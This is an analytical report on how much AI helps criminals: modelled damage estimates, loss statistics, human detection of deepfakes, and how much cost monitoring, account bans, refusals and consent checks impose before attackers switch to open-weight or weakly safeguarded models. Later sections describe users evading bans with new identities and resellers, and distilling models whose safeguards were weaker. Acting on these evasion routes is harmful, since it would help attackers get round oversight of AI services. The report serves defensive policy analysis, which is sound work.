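Suppose 100 attackers who each made 10 attempts a year become 120 who each make 15. Volume uplift is 1.8. If the chance of success also rises from 5 to 6 percent and each success does the same damage, total damage is 2.16 times as high. The models leave out what attackers spend, so this figure doesn't measure uplift per dollar. A gang that did twice the harm by spending twice as much would still show an uplift of 2.

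With late-2025 AI, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought models already helped to personalise emails and research targets. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. The factor that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure, which AI doesn't supply.

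The phishing result fits the case for cheap text, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Cybench and BountyBench test technical hacking, not deception. The simulated experts therefore had to use a model's skill at breaking software to guess how well it would deceive people.

### Why did the model predict fewer espionage attacks?

In the elite state espionage scenario, AI reduced the modelled number of attacks, and the other factors fell too. The simulated experts attributed this to "operational friction", meaning that current AI tools might mislead such skilled attackers or slow them down. They acknowledged that a group this capable could probably limit the problem.

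Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline estimates had wide, lopsided ranges, with a small chance of very high values. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower and more even ranges, which lowers the average even if the most likely value doesn't fall. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the models calculate the average as

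(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 attacks a year but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely number to 11 but gives a range of 5 to 20, the average falls to 11.5. The model's estimate drops by about half even though the expert expected slightly more attacks.

The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies. The scenario involves malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, and the Russian group GTG-20006 has since used agents for much the same purpose while targeting drone makers. One group's case doesn't show that total attacks rose, but it is hard to reconcile with friction being AI's main effect.

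Other results may be too low as well. On the one scenario that both kinds of expert assessed, the humans expected a much larger rise in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. But the models also hold defences constant and assume that every attacker can get around safeguards, which pushes the estimates up. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. There are also few published models to compare these estimates with, as noted in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models self-spreading malware that destroys data.

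### Do reported losses agree?

If AI has made some crimes much cheaper, losses from those crimes should eventually rise, but the rise may be impossible to see. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence, at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could add $100 billion without moving the total outside that range, and GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly.

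As a narrower check, the FBI's complaint data show that AI-related complaints made up 2.2 percent of all complaints in 2025 and about 4 percent of losses, so their average loss was nearly twice as high. The table uses totals from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and the AI-related investment-fraud figures given earlier.

| Type of complaint | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Ratio |
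|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | $20,700 | $39,900 | 1.9 |
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | About $144,000 | 1.2 |
| Everything else | $13,100 | About $14,500 | 1.1 |

About two-thirds of the gap in average losses arises because investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, is more common among AI-related complaints. It makes up about 20 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of all complaints. The remaining third could reflect more effective scams, or people may just be more likely to suspect AI after losing a lot of money.

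AI-related complaints account for about 7 percent of investment-fraud losses but only about 1 percent of losses to business email fraud. This matches the table's order, where AI lowers the cost of mass fraud more than that of targeted fraud. But victims can recognise a deepfake advertisement more easily than an email written by a model, so the difference may reflect what people notice. The FBI uses the "AI Related" label only for tracking and adds it to complaints that already have another crime type.

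Dollar losses are almost useless for checking the top row. People under 20 filed 11,316 sextortion complaints in 2025, with losses of about $1.3 million, an average of $115 each. Many of those cases involved real pictures, but the small losses still show how little of this harm is financial. Hacking is also hard to measure with the FBI's data. Reported ransomware losses were only $32 million, which usually leaves out lost business and repairs.

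For hacking, a survey of victims is more informative. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches. The average breach cost $4.99 million, up 12 percent in a year, and attacks that used AI cost about $1 million more. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, a 56 percent increase.

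Even at face value, these figures explain only a small part of the rise in breach costs. The average breach cost about $535,000 more than a year earlier. If AI was involved in 25 percent of breaches, up from 16 percent, and added $1 million to each in both years, its wider use accounts for about $90,000 of the increase. The figures are also open to doubt, because IBM sells security products and victims can seldom tell for certain whether an attacker used AI. Financial services and energy companies made up 62 percent of the targets of AI-driven attacks, so some of the extra $1 million may reflect the victims' industries.

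### Why bigger scams may use more AI

Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The vendors sold face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

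The same testimony gives reason to doubt that the 4.5-fold difference reflects a large uplift. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake web pages, took in 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. It is hard to believe that a phishing kit makes a scammer 688 times more effective. More likely, large organisations buy kits, accounts and AI tools, while a lone scammer with one fake profile buys none of them.

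Differences in scam size alone could produce a gap this large, even if AI had no effect on takings. Suppose ten large scams take $5 million each and 90 small ones take $500,000 each. If the operators of eight large scams and eight small ones buy AI, the average scam that uses AI takes $2.75 million and the average scam that doesn't takes about $607,000, which is also a 4.5-fold difference.

Scammers who are already making money can also afford better tools, so their success can come before the purchase. The comparison leaves out costs too. If the scams linked to AI vendors had 4.5 times as many staff, accounts and advertisements, their uplift per dollar might be 1.

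According to the testimony, AI helps scammers both reach more victims and persuade them. Its figures support the first claim better. Scams linked to AI vendors received 35.1 payments a day and had a median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with 3.89 payments and $518 for scams without such links. Both figures are about nine times higher, so the typical payment was probably about the same size. This fits The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, which describes how the need for trained staff to hold long conversations used to limit a network's size. It would also fit a network that had hired more people.

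Chainalysis could run a better test with the same payment records by measuring how each scam's takings changed after it first paid an AI vendor, and comparing that with the change over the same period at similar scams that never did. This would avoid comparing large, established scams with new ones, but it still couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra staff at scams that added both in the same month.

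### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about seven times the total AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Before Binance had explained what happened, the commentator Eric Schiffer called the theft a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).

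Binance's own account describes mostly older methods. The operation began in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The hackers got into two engineers' computers using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and later drained the money through a third engineer's computer. On 20 October they also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' machines.

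Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that only the use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps involved a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a tampered tool for installing software, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so it benefits from attention to fake interviews, but these steps match Binance's account.

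The hackers may have used AI even for steps that didn't require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages or the malicious code, which would have saved them some labour. But the saving could hardly have decided whether the theft was worth attempting. Suppose the operation cost $2 million. With a prize of $6.3 billion, it would break even at one success in 3,150 attempts. Cutting the cost by 59 percent, as in the intrusion row, would save about $1.2 million, or 0.02 percent of the takings. Cheaper labour would matter to such a group mainly if it let them run more such operations at once.

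The internal AI tool is harder to value because the hackers didn't pay for it and its contribution depends on how else they could have reached those two computers. If another route would have taken a week, the tool saved a week's work, but if there was no other route, it may have made the theft possible.

A database that labels incidents by whether AI was involved would still record the whole $6.3 billion as an AI-related loss. That one entry would put intrusion far ahead of every other kind of AI misuse, even if the hackers' own AI had saved them almost nothing.

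## When does realism decide whether an attack succeeds?

The cost comparisons so far have mostly assumed that an operation does as much harm with AI as without it. More realistic fakes could increase the harm, because a scammer earns nothing from a target who recognises a fake and hangs up. If realism determines how many targets fall for a scam, a better fake may be worth more to an attacker than a cheaper one. Lyu argues that voice cloning has already crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", since a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a clone with natural pauses, emotion and breathing. Lyu also expects fakes that adapt to people in real time, which would remove more of the flaws that victims can still notice.

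The case against ranking threats by realism is that output only has to be convincing enough for its setting. Once few targets notice anything wrong, making the output more realistic can fool only those few as well, and an attacker's results depend mainly on how many attempts the budget covers.

### What is a better fake worth?

A simple conversion curve shows how both arguments can be right. Let b be the share of targets who would comply if nothing gave the fake away, and d the share who notice the fake and refuse. Then

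conversion rate = b(1 − d).

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that b is 2 percent and that each attempt costs 10 cents.

| Quality of the fake | Share who notice (d) | Conversion rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 0.2% | $50.00 |
| Fair | 50% | 1.0% | $10.00 |
| Good | 10% | 1.8% | $5.56 |
| Nearly perfect | 1% | 1.98% | $5.05 |

Improving realism from crude to fair multiplies successes by five, so the attacker could pay up to five times as much per attempt without paying more per success. Improving it from good to nearly perfect saves only 51 cents per success, as much as cutting the price of an attempt from 10 cents to about 9.

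The value of more realism depends on what share of real targets notice the fakes that attackers already have. If that share is d, a flawless fake would multiply successes by 1/(1 − d). The value also depends on how long the fake has to last, so a ten-second voicemail needs much less realism than a live conversation. If a conversation gives the victim 20 chances to notice something, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing the caller, only 36 percent of calls go undetected. Reducing that chance to 1 percent raises the figure to 82 percent.

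### How well do people recognise fakes?

In most experiments, participants know that some of the material is fake and have to identify it. Guessing usually gives an accuracy of 50 percent. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent.

| Material | Average accuracy | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
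| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |

All four intervals include 50 percent, but they are so wide that the averages are a poor guide to any particular fake. For faces alone, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and got 56.1 percent. That is statistically better than chance but not much use to someone deciding whether to trust a profile photo.

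Newer experiments suggest that how convincing a fake is depends heavily on the generator, and that newer generators are not always more convincing. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on single photos of faces. Before training, participants' accuracy was about 57 percent when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, about 78 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5, and about 89 percent with Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose faces often looked too perfect. But the researchers did not retouch the images, while a criminal can make 50 faces and keep the best one.

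Results differed for photographs of objects. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 people judged whether pictures of the kind customers send to insurers and shops, such as dented cars and spoiled food, were real or AI-generated. They were right 64.8 percent of the time overall. They caught 93 percent of the fakes from the weakest of six generators but only 48.5 percent from the strongest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The average is a poor guide to the risk because a forger can choose the strongest generator.

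In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people watched 36 silent video clips and judged them correctly 60 percent of the time. They recognised 79 percent of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. Each method had only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed these figures a lot.

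*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest recent test of whether people can detect fake voices, used an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players identified 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 percent in a 2021 version of the game. But they caught only 61.3 percent of fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a scammer to use. The game also told players the answer after every clip, which helped them improve.

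In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 300 listeners recognised 60.8 percent of a commercial service's clones as AI, a similar figure. The lowest figure for voices comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which participants judged short scam-call openings correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. That experiment had 22 participants, two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

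Šlerka reported in February 2026 that people correctly identify high-quality deepfakes in only 24.5 percent of cases, a widely repeated figure. Sarfraz and colleagues give the same result as a 75.5 percent failure rate and trace it to a 2020 paper, so it does not measure how well people today detect current deepfakes.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that people correctly judged whether AI had written a text 58.4 percent of the time, but correctly judged whether its content was fake 68.1 percent of the time. A target can escape a scam without detecting AI. For example, someone who knows that tax offices don't accept gift cards can refuse a caller who demands them, even if the AI-generated voice is flawless.

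### Nobody warns the victim

*Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came closer to a real attack because the participants didn't know it was about deepfakes. The researchers sent 31 people five voice messages over WhatsApp. Each message made three claims about a country, and the participants had to find the false one. In one message, software had converted another person's speech into the narrator's voice. Twelve specialists rated this fake 3 out of 5, or "fair".

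Nobody reacted to the fake message during the game. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned poor sound quality, but only one described anything that suggested a deepfake. After the researchers revealed that one message was fake, 26 of the 31 participants correctly identified it. So the flaws were audible, but people who weren't looking for a fake took them for a bad recording.

If one person in 31 notices a fair-quality fake, a flawless one would raise the number of successes by only about 3 percent. The sample is small, and the true share who notice could plausibly be as high as 16 percent, but even then successes would rise by less than a fifth. This is good support for the threshold argument in casual conversation, but weaker support when money is at stake, because a request for $15,000 gives the listener a reason to be suspicious that a quiz about capital cities does not.

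Warnings seem to matter in written conversation too. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, cites one in which people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot judged correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who weren't warned.

There is less evidence that being busy or hurried makes people worse at detection. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), 30 people judged cloned voices of newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and this light load generally did not reduce their accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72 percent of the time and the slowest fifth 61 percent, probably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures. Neither experiment reproduced the panic of a call about an injured child. But on this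 evidence, laboratory tests overstate how well people detect fakes mainly because participants are told to look for them.

### Do crude fakes work as well?

Political misinformation often needs little realism. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED collected from elections in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars per case.

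Cheap fakes, which people make with ordinary editing or by putting false captions on real footage, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in one collection of falsehoods about the 2024 US election, and over 20 times as often as deepfakes in Bangladesh. Some of the most damaging stories needed no fabricated recording. Security expert Bruce Schneier, cited by PolitiFact, thinks AI did not drive two major falsehoods before the US election, one about people eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

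Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People readily accept a false story that fits what they already believe, and a better picture does little to convince anyone else. This explanation is persuasive for partisan rumours, but their figures measure how common and how costly the fakes were, not how many people believed them. A database of known deepfakes will also miss any that were realistic enough to go undetected.

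Cheap fakes can also be very realistic. One Indian video used jump cuts to remove the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The face and voice were really Gandhi's. Such a video is good evidence that propagandists can do without AI, but we can't conclude from it that viewers don't care about realism.

Later research gives some support to both sides. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a study in which people judged video deepfakes more accurate than cheap fakes and were more likely to share them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an experiment with written news, in which people rated AI-generated fake stories about 20 percent less accurate than human-written ones but shared both at about the same rate, roughly 12 percent. Realism may therefore affect belief more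 than spread. Neither result shows whether a realistic video changes more minds than the same claim in text, which a propagandist would need to know before paying for video.

According to *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), flagging an image as AI-generated may not be enough to remove its persuasive effect. The conversion curve assumes that a fake fails as soon as someone recognises it as fake, so it doesn't fit such cases or fake nudes.

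Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in their collection because more sophisticated videos could make a scam more convincing. But Šlerka quotes Kamil Malinka, who led the WhatsApp experiment, speculating that some scammers may use poor fakes deliberately to pick out gullible targets, as senders of the Nigerian emails do.

### Where a fake has to be good

Realism matters most when someone, or some machine, checks the output before anything else can happen.

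An automated identity or voice check with a fixed pass mark rejects every fake below it and accepts every fake above it, so a small improvement can turn complete failure into success. Malinka says that face or voice matching alone can't stop a good enough fake, because the features it measures are the same as the original's. Banks therefore also need to check that a live person is present and run deepfake detectors, but Malinka considers both unreliable against current attacks. Müller and Choong's detector did comparatively well, with 94.5 percent accuracy overall, but only 83.7 percent on speech from systems that work like language models.

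Attackers who can retry at low cost can partly make up for a less realistic fake here. If a fake has a 5 percent chance of passing and each try is independent, an attacker with 20 tries has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. With only three tries, that chance falls to 14 percent, but a fake that passes half the time would raise it to 88 percent. Realism therefore helps the attacker most where the bank limits attempts.

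**Live impersonation of someone the victim knows.** Knowing the real person seems to offer little protection. Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners a real voice and its clone, and the listeners took them for the same person about 80 percent of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people who sounded alike. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), about two dozen participants spotted only 23 percent of fake videos of celebrities they knew well.

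A live impostor also has to answer questions and know what the real person would know. Criminals often avoid this by keeping the fake's part short, so that it has to be convincing only briefly, as in the Arup fraud. Šlerka describes an American, Sharon Brightwell, who heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing about a car accident. A man posing as a lawyer then took over the call, and Brightwell handed over $15,000.

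Forged evidence sent to an insurer or a court, such as a photo of a damaged car, has to survive inspection by someone with a reason to doubt it. But that person can't simply reject whatever looks suspicious, because some genuine evidence looks suspicious too. If an insurer received 10,000 photos, 200 of them fake, and its staff did as well as the participants in Tan and colleagues' study, they would catch about 131 fakes but also reject about 3,500 genuine photos, or about 27 for every fake caught.

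The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite error. They accepted all 200 genuine photos but caught an average of only 5.9 percent of the fakes from the strongest generator. An insurer that relied on them would wrongly flag few honest customers but miss nearly every forger who used that generator.

### Denying what really happened

Realistic fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI produced it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan list it among the real dangers of AI, even though they think the threat of political deepfakes is exaggerated.

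Uplift per dollar can't measure this harm, however many genuine recordings the public comes to distrust. Denying that a genuine recording is real costs nothing and requires no AI, and the liar may have no connection with the people whose fakes made the denial believable.

Müller and Choong found signs of such distrust. Players of their game correctly accepted 72.7 percent of genuine recordings in 2021 but only 64.1 percent in the new version. Some of this fall may be due to the recordings, because the new game used collections that did not exist in 2021. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* found that participants rejected 28 percent of genuine videos of less familiar people, compared with 10 percent for well-known celebrities. A local official may therefore have more success than a president in dismissing a genuine video as fake.

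Distrust may be greatest where people have little experience of AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, suggests that limited exposure may lead people to overestimate what AI can do and so discount real images and recordings. Real footage can also look AI-generated for ordinary reasons. Verdict describes a 2015 video of the British MP Rachael Maskell that spread in 2024 as if it were new. Her lips seemed out of sync with her words and the BBC logo appeared to move, but the speech was real.

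Laboratory figures probably overstate this distrust for the same reason they overstate detection. People told to look for fakes will find some among genuine recordings. But insurers and refund departments increasingly have to look for fakes, so the figures may be more accurate for them. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study rejected 51 percent of genuine receipts. When a shop rejects a genuine receipt, the customer loses money even if no forger has ever targeted the shop.

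## How much cost can a safeguard add before attackers switch tools?

Cost imposition is the extra time or money that a safeguard makes an attacker spend. For example, when an AI company bans a propagandist's account, the propagandist has to spend time opening another. But the propagandist could also hire writers or run a model that nobody monitors, and has reason to switch once the monitored model becomes the more expensive choice. Switching to another tool, target or method is called displacement, and it limits how much expense a safeguard on any one model can add.

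### What detection costs a propagandist

Musser added monitoring to the propaganda model described earlier. Each draft has a probability λ of detection, and each detection carries a penalty P, mostly the time spent setting up a new account. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ to the average cost of a draft. The AI company also sees the drafts the propagandist rejects, so if only a share p of drafts are usable, monitoring adds Pλ/p to the average cost of a usable post.

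Musser assumes, "perhaps generously", that each detection takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, an average penalty of $6.84. The table applies that penalty to a campaign of ten million usable posts, assuming that 75 percent of drafts are usable and that the propagandist keeps using the model whatever it costs.

| Detection rate per draft | Added cost per draft | Added cost of the campaign |
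|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07 cents | $9,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 cents | $91,000 |
| 1% | 6.8 cents | $912,000 |
| 4% | 27 cents | $3.6 million |
| 10% | 68 cents | $9.1 million |

AI would save the propagandist about $3 million on a campaign of this size, so a detection rate below 0.1 percent hardly affects the choice to use it. Musser estimates that the incentive to use the model disappears at a detection rate of about 4 percent, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 12 percent. At 10 percent, using the model made financial sense under almost none of the combinations of wages and working speeds that Musser tried.

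### The next-best model sets the limit

Those rates apply only if the propagandist's sole alternative is to pay human writers. Now suppose there is also an unmonitored open-weight model. Let p₁ be the share of usable drafts from the monitored model and p₂ the share from the open-weight one. Checking and computing a draft costs w/(αL) + IC, as before, and Musser assumes that this is the same for both models. A usable post then costs (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)/p₁ from the monitored model and (w/(αL) + IC)/p₂ from the other. The monitored model is cheaper only while

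Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC)(p₁ − p₂)/p₂.

Suppose checking and computing cost 9.8 cents per draft, in line with Musser's average inputs, and that 90 percent of the monitored model's drafts are usable, compared with 81 percent of the open-weight model's. Without monitoring, a usable post costs 10.9 cents with the monitored model and 12.1 cents with the open-weight model. Monitoring can therefore add at most 9.8 × 0.09/0.81, or 1.09 cents per draft, before the open-weight model becomes cheaper. If each detection carries a penalty of $6.84, the propagandist switches when the detection rate passes about 0.16 percent, or one draft in 630.

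If human writers at 44 cents a post were the only alternative, the same propagandist would stay until the rate reached about 4.4 percent. A slightly worse rival therefore cuts the maximum cost of monitoring by a factor of 27, from about $3.3 million to $121,000 over ten million posts. (Musser also gives a maximum of $740,000 when the two models' drafts are usable 75 and 70 percent of the time, but the formula yields only about $93,000 with average inputs.)

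The formula leaves out the fixed cost of switching, which Musser considers separately. If adapting an open-weight model costs $600 and makes it as good as a monitored model with a 0.1 percent detection rate, switching saves money only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Propagandists may also keep using a monitored model out of habit. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message by mistake, which suggests their operators were using a monitored model carelessly.

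Fixed costs matter even more to someone who wants one fake nude of a classmate. Suppose setting up an open-weight image model takes three hours, valued at $15 an hour. The setup costs $45 for a single picture, but less than half a cent per picture for 10,000. A small obstacle might therefore stop a casual abuser and make no difference to a commercial operator. A safeguard can probably add only about $10 before the casual abuser switches tools, because nudify services have already done the setup and have charged about that much for a month's access. The drop in Grok's output when X began charging for images fits this account, although nobody knows how many users went to another service.

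Some models are also harder to switch to than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but identifies highly motivated users as a concern. Often someone else has already removed the safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such modified models published on the sharing platform Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 1,643 applications built on such models and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. These counts don't measure how many attackers use the software.

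### How good are the unmonitored alternatives?

Nobody publishes p₁ and p₂ for criminal tasks, so general comparisons of closed and open-weight models have to stand in for them.

For text, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months matters little for short propaganda posts, which older models already wrote well. If 95 percent of the closed model's drafts are usable and 94 percent of the open-weight model's are, monitoring can add only a tenth of a cent to the cost of each draft before the propagandist switches to the open-weight model, which happens at a detection rate of 0.015 percent.

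The testing company Artificial Analysis asks people to choose between two unlabelled pictures or voice clips and turns their votes into Elo scores. On its *Text to Image Leaderboard* in September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 1195 and the best open-weight model 1035, so people should prefer OpenAI's picture about 72 percent of the time. The gap is smaller for speech. On the *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, the best open-weight voice scored 1123, behind the leader's 1229 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at 1062.

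Open-weight video models have almost caught up with the leading models. In June, the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was 235 points behind the leaders. MiniMax, a Chinese company, has since published the weights of its H3 model, which ranked second for making video from text and third for animating a still image, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. Only two points separate the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, so third place is hardly a disadvantage. However, MiniMax did not release the module for higher-resolution video.

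| Output | Open-weight gap | Likely limit on added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About four months | Almost nothing for short posts |
| Voice | 106 Elo points | Low if either voice would convince the victim |
| Image | 160 Elo points | Low for simple fakes, higher for forgeries that someone will inspect |
| Video | Almost none | Almost nothing, except where high resolution matters |
| Agent actions | Four to seven months in hacking | High for the hardest targets, unless the open-weight model is much cheaper |

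The Elo scores are a rough guide to the limit, because voters choose the output they prefer, while a criminal needs only an output that works. The speech ranking also compares ready-made voices, not clones of particular people.

The last row is based on two estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months by October. The same source also reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker may not even have to remove any safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help agents develop exploits.

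Musser's assumption that both models cost the same to run is reasonable for propaganda, where wages are most of the cost, but not for agents. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Suppose that on a harder task at the same prices, Opus succeeds 60 percent of the time and GLM 20 percent. If both models cost $15.17 per attempt, monitoring could add up to $30.34 per attempt before the attacker switched to GLM. With GLM at $6.12, the limit is $3.19. An attacker using stolen access pays far less than $15.17 for Opus, which raises the limit again.

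### What happens after a ban?

Anthropic's September report has the most detailed public evidence of what people do when they lose access. Much of that evidence concerns researchers and AI companies in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models, so it may not apply equally to scammers.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its users could therefore switch models for a single question and keep Claude for everything else, an option the formula omits.

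In another case, safeguards limited the help a user got, even though they did not keep the user out. A researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because its stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given. Pushing an attacker to a worse tool can therefore reduce harm even if the attacker never gives up.

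Mass bans did little to stop Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of running more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its own models. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Even if Alibaba lost 10,000 accounts in all, it would have lost only one per 15,100 exchanges (0.007 percent), far below the rate at which bans would start to matter to Musser's propagandist.

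Resellers also make each ban cheaper for the attacker, because they create accounts by the thousand. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days. At Musser's $6.84 each, the accounts would have cost about $36,800, but an organised reseller probably pays much less. The next table uses the earlier prices for phone verifications and forged documents. It shows how the price of a replacement account changes the detection rate at which the propagandist in our example switches tools.

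| Cost of replacing a banned account | Detection rate at which the propagandist leaves |
|---|---|
| $0.26 (one US phone verification) | 4.2% |
| $6.84 (Musser's average) | 0.16% |
| $21.84 (the same, plus a $15 forged document) | 0.05% |
| $76.84 (the same, plus a $70 document) | 0.014% |

Identity checks can therefore make up for poor detection. But in every row, the propagandist switches tools when monitoring adds 1.09 cents per draft, and a stricter identity check reaches that limit sooner without raising it.

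Anthropic asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. It has not published figures on how many attackers this stops. Kirk recommends passkeys, login credentials that are hard to share or create in bulk, and says Okta has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells identity products, and it may not have seen such fraud because fraudsters prefer the many sites that don't require passkeys.

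The clearest case of switching involves Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fable's safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

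Zhipu did what the formula predicts, except that its alternatives were commercial models, including one of Anthropic's. A company that protects its newest model but keeps selling a capable older one with weaker safeguards lowers its own limit. Distillation can lower the limit for every company. If Zhipu successfully copies a closed model, p₂ rises, and criminals with no connection to Zhipu get a better alternative. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 already leads the open-weight models in hacking, and Anthropic warns that safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Anthropic competes with these companies and is the only source for most of these details.

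### Refusals and consent checks

Unlike a ban, a refusal lowers p₁, the share of usable outputs. If p₁ falls below p₂, the attacker leaves even if the company does no monitoring. That protects the company's own service, but other models may still comply, as several did in Squire's delivery-scam experiment.

A voice-cloning company can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, a check that text generation doesn't offer. When Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning companies in 2025, four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical means of confirming consent and relied on the customer's word. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made cloning without consent harder. A scammer they turned away could have gone to any of the other four, so a consent check at one company added little more than the effort of opening an account elsewhere. If all six had adopted strong checks,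 the next alternative would have been an open-weight model, which takes more effort to set up but can be used without any company asking for consent.

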